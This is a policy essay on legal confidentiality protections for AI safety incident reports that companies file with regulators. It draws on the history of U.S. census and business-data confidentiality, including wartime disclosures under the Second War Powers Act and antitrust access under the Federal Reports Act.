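# Confidentiality firewalls for the information AI regulators collect

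## What a confidentiality firewall is and why AI regulation raises the question

A confidentiality firewall is a legal rule that stops information given to one government agency from reaching agencies with other purposes, or from being used by them. In the best-known American example, the Census Bureau may use the answers it collects only to produce statistics, so a tax inspector or a police officer has no right to read them.

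The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because governments have begun to make companies report dangers in their own products. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report serious safety incidents to the state. Bills in Congress would require similar reporting to the federal Department of Commerce. The offices that receive these reports are civilian and responsible for public safety. The question is what stops an intelligence service, the military or a police force from asking for the reports and using them for its own ends.

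Another agency might ask for these reports because of what they contain. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would require developers to describe any model capability that could materially speed up offensive cyber operations. They would also have to report evidence that a model can automate AI research, if that has serious implications for national security or public safety. A safety regulator would read such a report as a warning, but a military cyber unit could use it to find models with capabilities it wants.

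### The charge and the reply

Critics of civilian AI oversight argue that it would give security agencies a source of information, even if its designers don't intend it to. Most of these critics are talking about regulation as a whole, not about reports. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts that some regulation is needed but does not know how to design a regulatory apparatus that could not be used for a government takeover. *AI regulation is unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the precedent of nuclear technology, where governments strictly regulated civilian use while racing each other to build weapons. It concludes that governments with military ambitions will write AI rules that preserve the most dangerous uses. The worry is fairly concrete for incident reports, because an agency can copy and forward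 them.

A dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic made the worry harder to dismiss. Anthropic's Pentagon contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and decisions to kill made by AI alone. The Pentagon demanded that the company drop both restrictions. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen then accused advocates of AI regulation of hypocrisy, writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), who had called for government oversight for years, replied in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* that what matters is how the government gets involved, on what terms and to what end. A person can support a fire chief's power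 to close streets and still object if the chief takes bribes to let people through.

That answers the hypocrisy charge. It is a weaker answer to the worry about reports, because it assumes that the terms of government involvement will hold. If a security agency can get around the terms set by a reporting law, the distinction between good and bad kinds of involvement protects nobody.

So the reply has to be that a statute can wall the reports off. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends creating such a database through legislation, partly because legislation would allow strict confidentiality guarantees. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht goes further and argues that civilian reporting works against control by the security agencies. He thinks American AI policy is sliding towards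 the intelligence community through a series of improvised reactions. As long as civilian agencies take part, he argues, some political oversight survives and Congress can still correct the course. Reporting incidents to the government also makes it less likely that the intelligence agencies will work out what happened and act on it alone. The argument depends on the civilian agency being able to refuse to hand over its files, a condition Leicht does not discuss.

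Not everyone who supports AI incident reporting wants a firewall. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency have "intelligence-gathering" authority to investigate the cause. Under this design, the reports are meant for security use. Legislators who want a firewall therefore have to write it into the law.

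### Five protections called "confidentiality"

When a statute makes a report "confidential", the word can refer to any of five protections. A law can grant one without the others, and assuming they come together causes much confusion. The census law, Title 13 of the U.S. Code, contains several of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the law's main provisions.

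*Secrecy from the public* is the most familiar kind. A public-records exemption lets an agency refuse to release documents requested under a freedom-of-information law, but it doesn't limit what the agency can send to other agencies. Some proposals treat this protection as all there is to confidentiality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* includes a plan for a national AI incident hub that would encourage reporting by guaranteeing that only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. That guarantee would help a company worried about its competitors but not one worried about the Pentagon, which is a government agency.

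*Limits on sharing* control which officials may see a record. Title 13 sets a strict limit. Almost no one except the sworn officers and employees of the Commerce Department and its Census Bureau may examine an individual return, and outsiders who help the bureau must swear to follow the same rules. A need-to-know rule is looser. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill still before a House committee according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, would have the Commerce Department restrict incident reports to personnel with "a specific need to know". Such a rule keeps out casual readers, but it does not settle who decides that a need exists or whether an officer of another agency can have one. The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, so some copies would leave the department by design.

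*Limits on use* govern what a reader may do with a record after receiving it lawfully. The general principle is purpose limitation, which means that an agency may use information only for the purpose for which it collected it. Under Title 13, for example, officials may use census answers only for the statistical purposes for which people supplied them. Use limits can also restrict some agencies more than others. The AI Incident Reporting Act would shield developers from their regulators much better than it would shield their reports from security agencies. The bill would forbid federal, state and local governments to use a report to regulate the developer that sent it or to bring an enforcement action against that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce share reports with the intelligence community and law enforcement, which would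 be bound by the same restrictions on use. But under the bill's rule of construction, none of those restrictions may limit any agency's use of the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.

*Immunity from compulsory process* means that nobody can compel disclosure of the record with a subpoena, a warrant or a court order. Laws often provide part of this immunity by barring the record as evidence. Title 13 keeps census returns out of judicial and administrative proceedings unless the person or business that supplied them consents. The U.S. Code's provisions on cyber-incident reports bar their use as evidence and exempt them from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. An evidence bar removes a litigant's reason to demand the record, but it matters less to an intelligence analyst, or to a detective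 who wants a lead and will find admissible evidence later.

*Penalties for disclosure* fall on the individual official. A present or former Census Bureau employee who wrongfully discloses a return faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and a later general statute may allow a higher fine. The penalty gives a junior official a personal reason to refuse an improper order, but it does not deter transfers that the law permits, because it applies only to wrongful disclosure.

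California's SB 53 shows that a law can provide one of these protections without the others. Section 22757.13, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the California Public Records Act. It also lets the state's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services send them to the Legislature, the Governor, "the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". The officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but they may still send the report. The section doesn't limit what recipients do with a report, protect it from subpoena, or penalize officials who disclose it.

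### Statistical and administrative data

The census law can be so strict because the Census Bureau never does anything to the people who answer. The law defines a statistical purpose as the "description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups" without identifying the people or organisations in them. The bureau uses the names on census forms to avoid counting anyone twice, and has no use for them after that. By contrast, an agency collects administrative data about an identifiable person or company so that it can assess a tax, pay a benefit, grant a licence, open an investigation or take some other action.

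Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace the American version of this distinction to statisticians of the late nineteenth century, who expected businesses to answer fully and truthfully only if tax offices, regulators, congressional investigators and competitors could not read the replies. In the early 1900s, the Census Bureau was in the same department as the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies during Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts. According to the statistician Walter Willcox, writing from memory in 1914, the secretary of the department ordered the census director to open manufacturers' returns to the Bureau of Corporations, and the director refused because his office had collected them under a pledge of secrecy. The dispute went to the cabinet, which sided with the director. Congress then wrote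 the principle into the statute for the 1910 census, which allowed the bureau to use business returns "only for the statistical purposes" for which businesses had supplied them.

Purpose limitation is easy for a statistical agency to accept, since it forbids only uses the agency never wanted. It is harder for an agency that has to act on what it learns, as the agencies that receive AI incident reports do. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the federal standards institute, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, as distinct from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical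 industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They write that an agency that receives a report can share the information, disclose it, conduct an audit or take regulatory action. The agency has to know which company is involved to do either of the last two.

The AI laws make reporting a duty, and the reports are meant to prompt a response. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force, within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act would go further by empowering the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. A reporting system built purely for learning might come close to a statistical one. Wei and Heim separate learning from accountability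 and find that few systems serve both, since people who would report voluntarily keep quiet if a fine may follow.

AI reporting does produce statistics as a by-product, since SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from 2027. But anonymity protects frontier AI companies less than it protects people who answer a census, because there are very few such companies and millions of census respondents. The same commentary puts the number of companies in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act at roughly five, so anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which of them had a reported incident.

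The administrative character of the reports also rules out the simplest firewall, one that forbids all sharing. Suppose a developer reports that thieves have copied a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. The report is of little use if the office that receives it may not tell the police. A legislature would have to write a rule that permits some uses and forbids others, so that investigators may use the report to catch the thieves but a military agency may not use it to decide which company's model it wants next. Officials then have to judge whether the rule allows each request, often in a hurry and usually when the requesting agency says lives are at stake.

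### Three ways a firewall can fail

The most obvious danger is that *the legislature changes the law*. Congress did so in March 1942, when the Second War Powers Act set aside the confidentiality provisions of the Census Act for the duration of the war. Legislators can do this without having the earlier promise in mind, because a clause such as "notwithstanding any other provision of law" overrides confidentiality rules it doesn't name. A recent example in the U.S. Code will require any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to pass it within 24 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, "notwithstanding any other provision of law or regulation", once the final rule under the statute takes effect. On its face, this duty would cover a report to the Commerce Department that hackers had stolen a model's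 weights. CISA would have to honour any stricter duty of confidentiality that bound the sending agency, so the report would keep its protections. Other override clauses may lack that condition, and no statute can stop a later legislature from passing one.

A law can also remain in force but fail to protect information because *officials read an exception broadly or ignore the rule*. In his proclamation for the 1910 census, President Taft assured the public that the census had nothing to do with taxation. Anderson and Seltzer found that by 1922 the census director was admitting that his bureau regularly gave the tax authorities children's ages so that they could enforce a tax on firms employing child labour. He disliked the practice, but it continued. Much depends on who holds the office. When a congressional committee threatened to subpoena his records on car makers, Ethelbert Stewart, who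 ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the same decade, is said to have replied that he would burn them first. Tighter wording and criminal penalties help against this kind of failure. The national-security exception in the AI Incident Reporting Act would make such failure more likely, because almost any fact about a dangerous model bears on some risk to national security and an official would hardly need to stretch the exception to use it.

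An agency may also get the same information elsewhere without breaching the firewall. In the St. Regis Paper case of 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that confidentiality covered the census forms held by the Census Bureau but not the copies a company had kept in its own files. Congress extended protection to such copies the next year. An AI developer keeps far more than a copy of its report, including test results, logs and internal messages, and current drafting deliberately leaves these unprotected. The cyber-incident law protects only material created for the sole purpose of making a report. The AI Incident Reporting Act preserves liability that someone can establish from independent sources. Both provisions are justified, because without them a company could shield damaging evidence by reporting it. Security agencies may not need the company's files either. Leicht describes an executive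 order that gives the government a nominally voluntary route to examine frontier models before release, with the National Security Agency defining which models count. An agency with that access could comply fully with a reporting law's firewall and still learn most of what the reports contain.

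## Census records in the two world wars

In peacetime, census officials have used Title 13, the federal census law, to turn away even FBI agents with a search warrant. During the Second World War, Congress suspended an earlier version of the law's confidentiality protection for five years. The Census Bureau then gave other agencies confidential information about companies and, in at least one case, a list of named people.

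### What Title 13 forbids

Section 9 of *Title 13* of the U.S. Code restricts the use of census answers to statistics and allows only sworn staff to see individual returns. It also forbids the department to publish figures that would identify a person or business. The section names the Secretary of Commerce, so these prohibitions bind the Secretary as well as the Census Bureau's staff. In the quarrel over the Bureau of Corporations, a census director had to defy an order from his superior, but today a superior who gave that order would be breaking the law. Congress has added specific exceptions, such as one for local officials who help with address lists. Since 1962 the section has also protected the copies of census forms that companies and households keep.

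Section 8 covers information that lawfully leaves the bureau. The department may prepare special tabulations for outside customers, as long as the tables don't disclose what a particular respondent reported. Section 8(c) forbids anyone to use this material against the people who supplied it or the people it describes, except to prosecute violations of the census law. Section 214, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13* reproduces alongside section 9, makes wrongful disclosure a crime for anyone who has sworn to follow the rules.

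The FBI tested these provisions in August 1980, when four agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize completed questionnaires, according to *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the U.S. Census Bureau's own history of the subject. They were investigating alleged payroll fraud and made-up answers. An employee argued that the warrant did not override the census law, and alerted her superiors. The bureau's director, Vincent Barabba, and the head of the FBI then agreed that the forms would stay in the bureau's custody. Officials put them in a room with two locks and gave the FBI one of the keys. An agent had to be present whenever the door opened, but only sworn census employees could go in. The bureau re-interviewed the households itself and reported the discrepancies without revealing confidential answers.

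Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that local governments could not obtain even the bureau's address lists, either through discovery in a lawsuit or under the Freedom of Information Act. Like the FBI, they were blocked by a statute they could not change.

### Taft's promise and the draft cases

Congress protected companies' census answers twenty years before it protected individuals' answers. The 1909 act kept manufacturers' returns away from regulators, but that rule covered only business establishments. The law let the census director supply information about people for genealogical "and other proper purposes", and let him decide which purposes were proper.

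President Taft's proclamation for the 1910 census told the public that the census had nothing to do with taxation, "army or jury service", school attendance, immigration control or the enforcement of any law, and that nobody could be harmed by answering. A reader would naturally have taken this as a guarantee, but the census act gave no such guarantee for personal answers.

The difference became important in 1917, when the government began drafting men for the First World War. The bureau gave the Justice Department and local draft boards many transcripts from the 1910 census, especially for men arrested for draft evasion. A transcript gave evidence of a man's age, which determined whether he had to register. Some men requested their own transcripts because they weren't sure how old they were, and both sides used transcripts in draft cases. The bureau also estimated the number of men in each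 age group for the Provost Marshal General, who compared the estimates with the registration figures. Unlike these estimates, which were ordinary statistics, the transcripts helped the government prosecute named individuals with answers they or their families had given under Taft's assurance.

Anderson and Seltzer recount that Wilson administration officials defended the practice by arguing that a proclamation did not have the force of law. The officials were probably right about that, but the Solicitor General's opinion of June 1917 is harder to accept. He held that the director had discretion to hand over names and ages because it did not appear that this use would harm anyone. The men named faced conscription or prosecution, so the opinion makes sense only if neither counts as harm.

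The Justice Department again requested personal information in 1920, while that year's census was still under way. It wanted citizenship answers from Toledo, Ohio, for deportation cases. The legal advice described the census director as a kind of guardian who should keep the information from private uses that would hurt the people who had supplied it, but left him free to give personal answers to the government. Davis, in a history of census confidentiality, notes that an act of March 1919 had made unauthorised disclosure of personal data a felony. That penalty did not apply to the draft and deportation requests, because the director could authorise a disclosure himself.

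Congress closed most of this gap in 1929, with the support of census officials. The new act extended the "statistical purposes" rule from businesses to individuals. *Discussion*, a 2006 article by Anderson and Seltzer on wartime census confidentiality, also quotes a clause forbidding any use of the answers "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates". The first serious test came in 1930, when the Department of Labor's Women's Bureau, which intended no harm, asked for the names, addresses, occupations and employment status of women in Rochester, New York. The Attorney General decided that the new law barred the release. After that, the Census Bureau routinely refused requests from law-enforcement and security agencies, including investigators who wanted to check addresses that suspects had given as alibis.

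Even the 1929 act left some older permissions in place. For instance, the director could still give individual data to state governors and courts. Anderson (2022), in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*, dates the removal of most of this wording to 1976.

### From the FBI's request to the Second War Powers Act

The Census Bureau refused the FBI, among other agencies. In April 1940, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told the Attorney General that the Census Bureau had flatly refused numerous requests about people under investigation, one of whom was Japanese American. He said these refusals were why the Justice Department had drafted an amendment in late 1939, soon after war broke out in Europe. The amendment would have given the FBI and army and naval intelligence access to individual census answers.

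William Lane Austin, the census director, led the opposition to the draft. The main arguments were practical. The 1940 census was about to begin, and people might not answer if the FBI could read their replies. It was also a presidential election year. Budget Director Harold Smith recommended against sending the draft to Congress, and President Roosevelt agreed.

Neither argument had much force after 1940. In early 1941, after Roosevelt had won a third term, his administration forced Austin to retire. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Austin lost his job because of his resistance. His successor, J. C. Capt, had been an administrator in the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal employment agency, and had then handled political appointments for the 1940 census. Within days of taking over, Capt was working with the Secretary of Commerce to revive the proposal. The Senate passed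 his bill in August 1941, but despite his lobbying it stalled in the House, where the Census Committee was suspicious of it.

On December 11, four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt reminded Commerce Secretary Jesse Jones that the bureau was still under its confidentiality rules, and proposed an executive order to get around them. That effort failed. The Budget Director then refused to include a repeal in the administration's draft of the Second War Powers bill, a collection of emergency measures. On February 4, 1942, at Capt's urging, Jones sent the repeal as an amendment to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, avoiding the Census Committee, where the earlier bill had stalled. The Judiciary Committee approved the amendment quickly, and it became law on March 27 as section 1402 of the act.

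The purpose was public. *The New York Times* reported in February that government agencies wanted census information about enemy aliens, particularly Japanese, in coastal areas. At a Senate hearing in March, a senator explained that the census would supply names and addresses for the Army to check against its list of evacuees.

The final provision covered more records and more agencies than the FBI's original proposal:

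| | Justice Department draft, 1939 | Capt's bill, 1941 | Section 1402, 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Census Bureau records, including individual reports | Individual census reports | Any record in the Department of Commerce |
| Recipients | FBI, army intelligence, naval intelligence | Left to regulations | Any branch or agency of the government |
| Purpose | Espionage cases and other national-defence matters | The national defence programme | The conduct of the war |
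| Who decides | Attorney General, Secretary of War or Secretary of the Navy | Secretary of Commerce, under rules approved by the President | Secretary of Commerce, on a written request from the head of the agency |

Section 1402 was stricter than the 1939 draft in one respect. The Justice Department had wanted the heads of the security departments to decide when they needed access, while section 1402 left the decision with the Secretary of Commerce. That would have been a safeguard if the Commerce Department had wanted to refuse, but by 1942 its Secretary and his census director were asking Congress for the change.

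The 1929 law did give Austin grounds to refuse the FBI, and it forced the government to ask Congress for permission, which took more than two years. If the House committee had held out, or if Capt had shared his predecessor's views, the law might well have survived the war intact.

### The override clause and the executive order

Section 1402 of the U.S. *Second War Powers Act* (1942) is a clear example of an override clause. It begins "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and covers any record "now or hereafter in the possession of the Department of Commerce". The Secretary of Commerce could give such a record to any agency whose head requested it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war".

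The opening words of section 1402 overrode the 1929 act without mentioning it or the census. The words "now or hereafter" were worse for respondents, because they opened answers that people had already given in 1940 under a promise of confidentiality and could no longer take back. The clause also covered everything in the Department of Commerce, not only the Census Bureau's files. The AI bills in Congress would send incident reports to the same department, so a copy of section 1402 enacted today would reach those reports too, even if nobody had thought about AI when drafting it.

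Roosevelt added rules in Executive Order 9157, signed on May 9, 1942. An agency had to describe the record it wanted, name the official or office that would use it, and explain how that use would serve the war. It could not use the record for another purpose or show it to anyone the request did not cover. The Secretary of Commerce could impose further conditions. Under section 1402, a person who knowingly and wilfully broke the regulations committed a felony and faced up to two years in prison.

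This was still purpose limitation, but the purpose was now whatever the requesting agency had written down. The order required agencies to send a copy of their request to an outside office, the Division of Statistical Standards in the Bureau of the Budget, but only if the information was "of a statistical character". As Anderson and Seltzer point out, the worst breaches of statistical confidentiality were not for statistical purposes, so nobody had to report them to the division. The order also did not require anyone to notify the people or companies concerned.

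### Block counts and "meso data"

The most damaging census information contained no names. In 1942 the Army forced Japanese Americans out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. In a 2007 statement, the ACLU and other civil-rights groups put the number of people of Japanese ancestry affected at 120,000, most of them U.S. citizens.

The Census Bureau helped with the evacuation of Japanese Americans from the beginning. Early in 1942, at the war agencies' request, it transferred a statistician to California. He obtained a duplicate set of punch cards on Japanese Americans so he could count them without waiting for the bureau's usual publication schedule. The bureau supplied figures for areas as small as census tracts and single city blocks. A 1980 memorandum by Barabba cites a government report that called the 1940 census the single most important source of information for the evacuation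 and resettlement.

Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* lists seven states, from California to Arkansas, for which the bureau released block-by-block data. In LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau from 1998 to 2001, explained that such figures did not identify anyone but showed soldiers or officials which blocks to search. Once there, they could find out the names themselves.

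Anderson and Seltzer call this kind of table "meso data". They place it between macro data, which are totals for a country or a large region, and micro data, which are records of individuals. Meso data are counts for areas small enough that someone can use them to locate and target a vulnerable group. Confidentiality law has traditionally recognised only individual records and aggregates, and has protected only individual records.

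The distinction also bears on whether the 1942 tabulations were legal. The 1929 act still governed the work done before section 1402 took effect. In January Capt acknowledged to the bureau's advisory committee that the law required him to keep individual information confidential, but added that if the defence authorities wanted the names of missing Japanese Americans, he would give them "further means of checking individuals". On March 21, six days before section 1402 became law, he telegraphed his statistician Calvert Dedrick to proceed "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

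The usual defence of the tabulations is that a count of residents is not information about any one of them. A Census Bureau spokesman was still making this argument in *How the Census Bureau Sent Japanese-Americans to Concentration Camps* (Bovard, 1989). It is a reasonable reading of the ban on identifying individuals, but it fits less well with the 1929 act's clause on detriment, since the families on those blocks suffered from the use of the figures. The bureau's defenders could reply that a block total does not "relate" to any particular person in the sense the clause intended. In a statement to staff in 2000, Prewitt said the record was unclear on whether anyone had broken the rules on individual records, but that even full compliance would not excuse what had happened.

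Prewitt also believed that post-war safeguards would prevent a repetition. The bureau now suppresses small figures in its tables, for instance, and swaps matching households between areas so that readers cannot be sure they have identified a particular family. These methods help to protect individual households, but they do much less to hide where a minority lives, because a census is supposed to provide that information. In 2004 it emerged that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security small-area tabulations on Arab Americans.

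### The 1943 list and the company files

In August 1943, while investigating reported threats against President Roosevelt, the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The request went through the Secretary of the Treasury, whose department included the Secret Service, and the Census Bureau supplied the list. It included people whether or not there was any reason to suspect them. The 1929 act had forbidden releasing personal census information for an investigation.

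According to the ACLU's summary of the research, the information also reached the FBI and other agencies. Passing the list to those agencies would have violated Executive Order 9157 if the Treasury's request had not covered them. Anderson and Seltzer concluded, however, that the Census Bureau itself had broken no law by disclosing the information, as Fordham University reported when they presented their findings. Section 1402 had overridden the 1929 act, and an agency head could describe an investigation into threats against a wartime president as part of the conduct of the war. No evidence has emerged of similar lists for other parts of the country.

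Disclosures about companies were more common. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine episodes between August 1942 and November 1945. The requests came from several agencies that managed war production or prices, as well as the Departments of Agriculture, Labor and the Treasury and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. In five episodes the agencies wanted mailing lists of businesses, in a few cases for their own surveys. In the other four they wanted production figures for individual plants.

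The true number of requests was certainly higher. On August 14, 1942, Stuart Rice, who ran the Division of Statistical Standards, wrote to three agencies that had failed to send him copies of their requests. He listed 31 requests made in the 96 days after Roosevelt signed the executive order: 26 from the War Production Board, four from the Office of Price Administration and one from the Tariff Commission. Anderson and Seltzer calculate that the same rate over five years would produce about 600 requests for business data alone. The figure is rough because agencies may have made more requests at the beginning, when they were planning the war economy, but once the transfers became routine, agencies often went directly to census officials, and those requests are harder to trace.

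The correspondence suggests that officials treated the required written request as a formality and interpreted the conduct of the war broadly enough to include shop posters. In February 1943 the Treasury's War Savings Staff asked for mailing lists of department stores, clothing shops and other retailers so that it could send them posters advertising war bonds. The Under Secretary of Commerce replied that the executive order required a letter from the Secretary of the Treasury himself, but added that the bureau was already preparing and sending the lists "to avoid delays". The Secretary's letter arrived almost three weeks later, after the Treasury had received the lists.

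Only the TVA did not get the data it requested. Commerce was willing to release the figures that the Census Bureau had collected, despite its promise to the companies that answered the census. But some of the data came from a trade association, and the Secretary feared "severe criticism from the Industry" if he released that too. The TVA withdrew its request. This is the only documented case in which Commerce hesitated, but Anderson and Seltzer identified the episodes from letters in which the department granted access or agreed to it, so their list cannot show how often it refused.

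Businesses seem to have accepted these disclosures, most of which served war planning and procurement. Anderson and Seltzer did not examine how the agencies that received the company files used or kept the data.

### What came back in 1947

The wartime power in section 1402 was set to expire on December 31, 1944, unless Congress or the President ended it sooner. Any law it had amended would then be "in full force and effect as though this Act had not been enacted", so Congress would not have to pass the confidentiality rules again.

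The war lasted past the original deadline, and the notes to the U.S. Code's *Second War Powers Act, 1942* (2010) list amendments to the time limit in 1944, 1945 and 1946. Section 1402 stayed in force until the end of March 1947, when it lapsed with most of the other wartime controls and the 1929 act again governed the Census Bureau.

The change had a practical effect within months. Late in 1947 the Federal Munitions Board asked for confidential information from the census of manufactures. During the war it would probably have received the data after a short exchange of letters. This time the Commerce and Justice Departments, the Budget Bureau and the board negotiated at length. They agreed that the Census Bureau would release the information only if the companies that supplied it waived confidentiality.

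But the old law could protect only what the Census Bureau still held. Neither section 1402 nor the executive order required agencies to return or destroy their copies when the power expired. A company whose production figures had gone to the War Production Board in 1942 could not get them back in 1947. Officials also took much longer to repair the bureau's wider standard of confidentiality than to restore the statute. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Rejoinder*, estimate that the repair took almost twenty years.

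### The denials and the archives

The Census Bureau later gave the public a misleading account of these events. In a 1988 publication, it wrote that the War Department had wanted to relocate Japanese Americans in 1942 but could not get their names and addresses from the census. The bureau presented this as proof that confidentiality had held, without mentioning that Congress had suspended the confidentiality law in 1942. The bureau had never denied supplying the tabulations, but in his 2000 statement Prewitt admitted that it had often described its role in ways that obscured what it had done. He wrote that some of its documents even suggested it had protected the civil rights of Japanese Americans. He apologised on the bureau's behalf.

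In 2006 Hermann Habermann, deputy director of the Census Bureau, wrote that according to the documentary evidence the bureau had not violated the confidentiality provisions of the census law. He dismissed some other accounts as conspiracy theories and wrote that the government in 1942 understood the removal of Japanese Americans to be for the common good. He also acknowledged that Congress could remove the protections of Title 13.

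Anderson and Seltzer objected that this left out the bureau's own role. The Roosevelt administration had pressed for the change in the law, and the director of the Census Bureau had led the effort, so Congress had not suddenly decided on repeal. Anderson and Seltzer also denied that everyone in government had agreed on the common good. Hoover had thought that security did not justify a mass evacuation, and an experienced naval intelligence officer had independently reached the same conclusion. The two authors later called Habermann's claim that the bureau had stayed within the law "technically correct but misleading", because section 1402 had changed the law to permit the disclosures.

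Anderson and Seltzer found the 1943 request in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. Letters between departments had to pass through his office, and his files contained copies of the correspondence about section 1402. They found none of the matching originals or file copies in the Census Bureau's archived records, although the Commerce papers indicated that the bureau had kept some. Commerce was supposed to send the Division of Statistical Standards a report on every statistical request. Anderson and Seltzer located one such report, from 1944, in Commerce's files.

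Charles Louis Kincannon, who directed the bureau from 2002 to 2008, thought Anderson and Seltzer were reading too much into these gaps. In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009), he accused them of mistaking disorganised archives for a conspiracy. As evidence against a cover-up, he pointed to two documents from December 1942 that the bureau had kept among the papers of Philip Hauser, a former deputy director. He said these listed releases of individual-level data about both people and businesses. Anderson and Seltzer denied having alleged an organised cover-up, and welcomed his comment as the first clear acknowledgement by a senior bureau official that such records existed.

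The same documents raise a question about Habermann's defence, because they cover work the bureau did for the war agencies from December 1941 to November 1942, and section 1402 took effect only on March 27, 1942. If the bureau released any of the individual records before that date, it did so while the 1929 act was still fully in force.

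## Company reports and antitrust investigators, 1942 to 1991

The wartime power over census records lapsed in 1947, but another 1942 law, the Federal Reports Act, stayed in force. Congress had passed it that December, mainly to spare businesses from answering the same questions for several agencies. Antitrust lawyers at the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later used the act, along with their power to subpoena records, to seek answers that companies had given other agencies in confidence. Like today's AI developers, the respondents were often large companies in concentrated industries. They had legal departments and understood how their answers could be used against them.

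### The fourth condition of the Federal Reports Act

Stuart Rice of the Budget Bureau had been working on such a law since the late 1930s. According to Anderson and Seltzer, he and his colleagues drafted bills that would have let agencies share answers for statistical work but restricted sharing for "taxation, regulation, or investigation". The rule that Congress enacted, section 4(b), did not mention the purpose of the sharing. It let one agency pass a company's information to another if any of these four conditions held:

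- The agency released only totals or summaries.
- The agency had not declared the information confidential when it collected it.
- The company consented.
- The receiving agency had "authority to collect the information itself", and the law provided criminal penalties for refusing to supply it.

Under section 4(a), officials at the receiving agency faced the same penalties for unlawfully disclosing the information as the officials who had collected it. But these penalties did not stop the receiving agency from using the information against the company.

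In November 1942, an executive at a maker of electric heating equipment wrote to the Budget Director that many businessmen suspected the Treasury of passing their financial reports to the Labor Department. The director replied that "unimaginative" confidentiality rules had forced agencies to collect the same information twice, and that the bill would let him fix this. His reply made a good case for the bill but did little to address the businessmen's suspicion.

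Statistical agencies read the fourth condition as a way to save paperwork. If two of them could each require a factory to report its output, one could ask and then share the answer. The Justice Department read the condition more broadly. It argued that it had authority to collect a company's records itself because its lawyers could go to a grand jury, which could obtain a subpoena for them. On that reading, the condition excluded hardly any agency that investigates companies. A pledge of confidentiality would protect companies mainly from agencies that had no power to compel answers, and companies had the least reason to fear those agencies.

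The Budget Bureau encountered this problem in 1945, when the Justice Department requested figures on individual oil companies from the War Production Board and the Bureau of Mines. Clem Linnenberg, on Rice's staff, thought the department's reading was wrong. He wrote that Justice Department lawyers could only recommend that a grand jury ask for a subpoena, and that the grand jury was an arm of the court. But he concluded that the Budget Bureau had no power to make the department "stop pestering" the Bureau of Mines, or to forbid the Bureau of Mines to comply. The Budget Bureau could threaten to withhold approval of the Bureau of Mines's future questionnaires, but that would have hurt the statisticians more than the prosecutors.

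### The Bureau of Mines gives way

The Census Bureau could point to its own statute, Title 13, when antitrust lawyers cited the Reports Act. The Bureau of Mines, which collected oil statistics for the Interior Department, had little to rely on except a promise printed on its questionnaire. Companies answered voluntarily, and each ticked a box to say whether the bureau could disclose its figures. If a company ticked "no", the department promised to keep the figures in confidence, "except that they may be disclosed to defense agencies". The dispute that followed was only about access for antitrust lawyers, since the promise already allowed disclosure to defense agencies.

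The dispute grew out of the Suez crisis. After Egypt seized the canal in 1956, the Eisenhower administration helped the big American oil companies redirect supplies to western Europe while the Justice Department was investigating the companies for price-fixing. Petrol prices rose sharply in January 1957. At a Senate hearing, an assistant secretary of the Interior testified that he had no authority to act even if the price rose fifty cents a gallon. To repair the damage, Interior Secretary Fred Seaton told Congress on February 14 that he would cooperate with the antitrust investigation. Five days later, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked him to let the FBI and Justice Department lawyers inspect and copy all the Interior Department's petroleum files.

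Marling Ankeny, the director of the Bureau of Mines, objected. He warned that the bureau's whole programme would be in serious jeopardy if companies decided that the promise of confidentiality did not apply to the Justice Department. The Interior Department backed him and withheld the confidential files.

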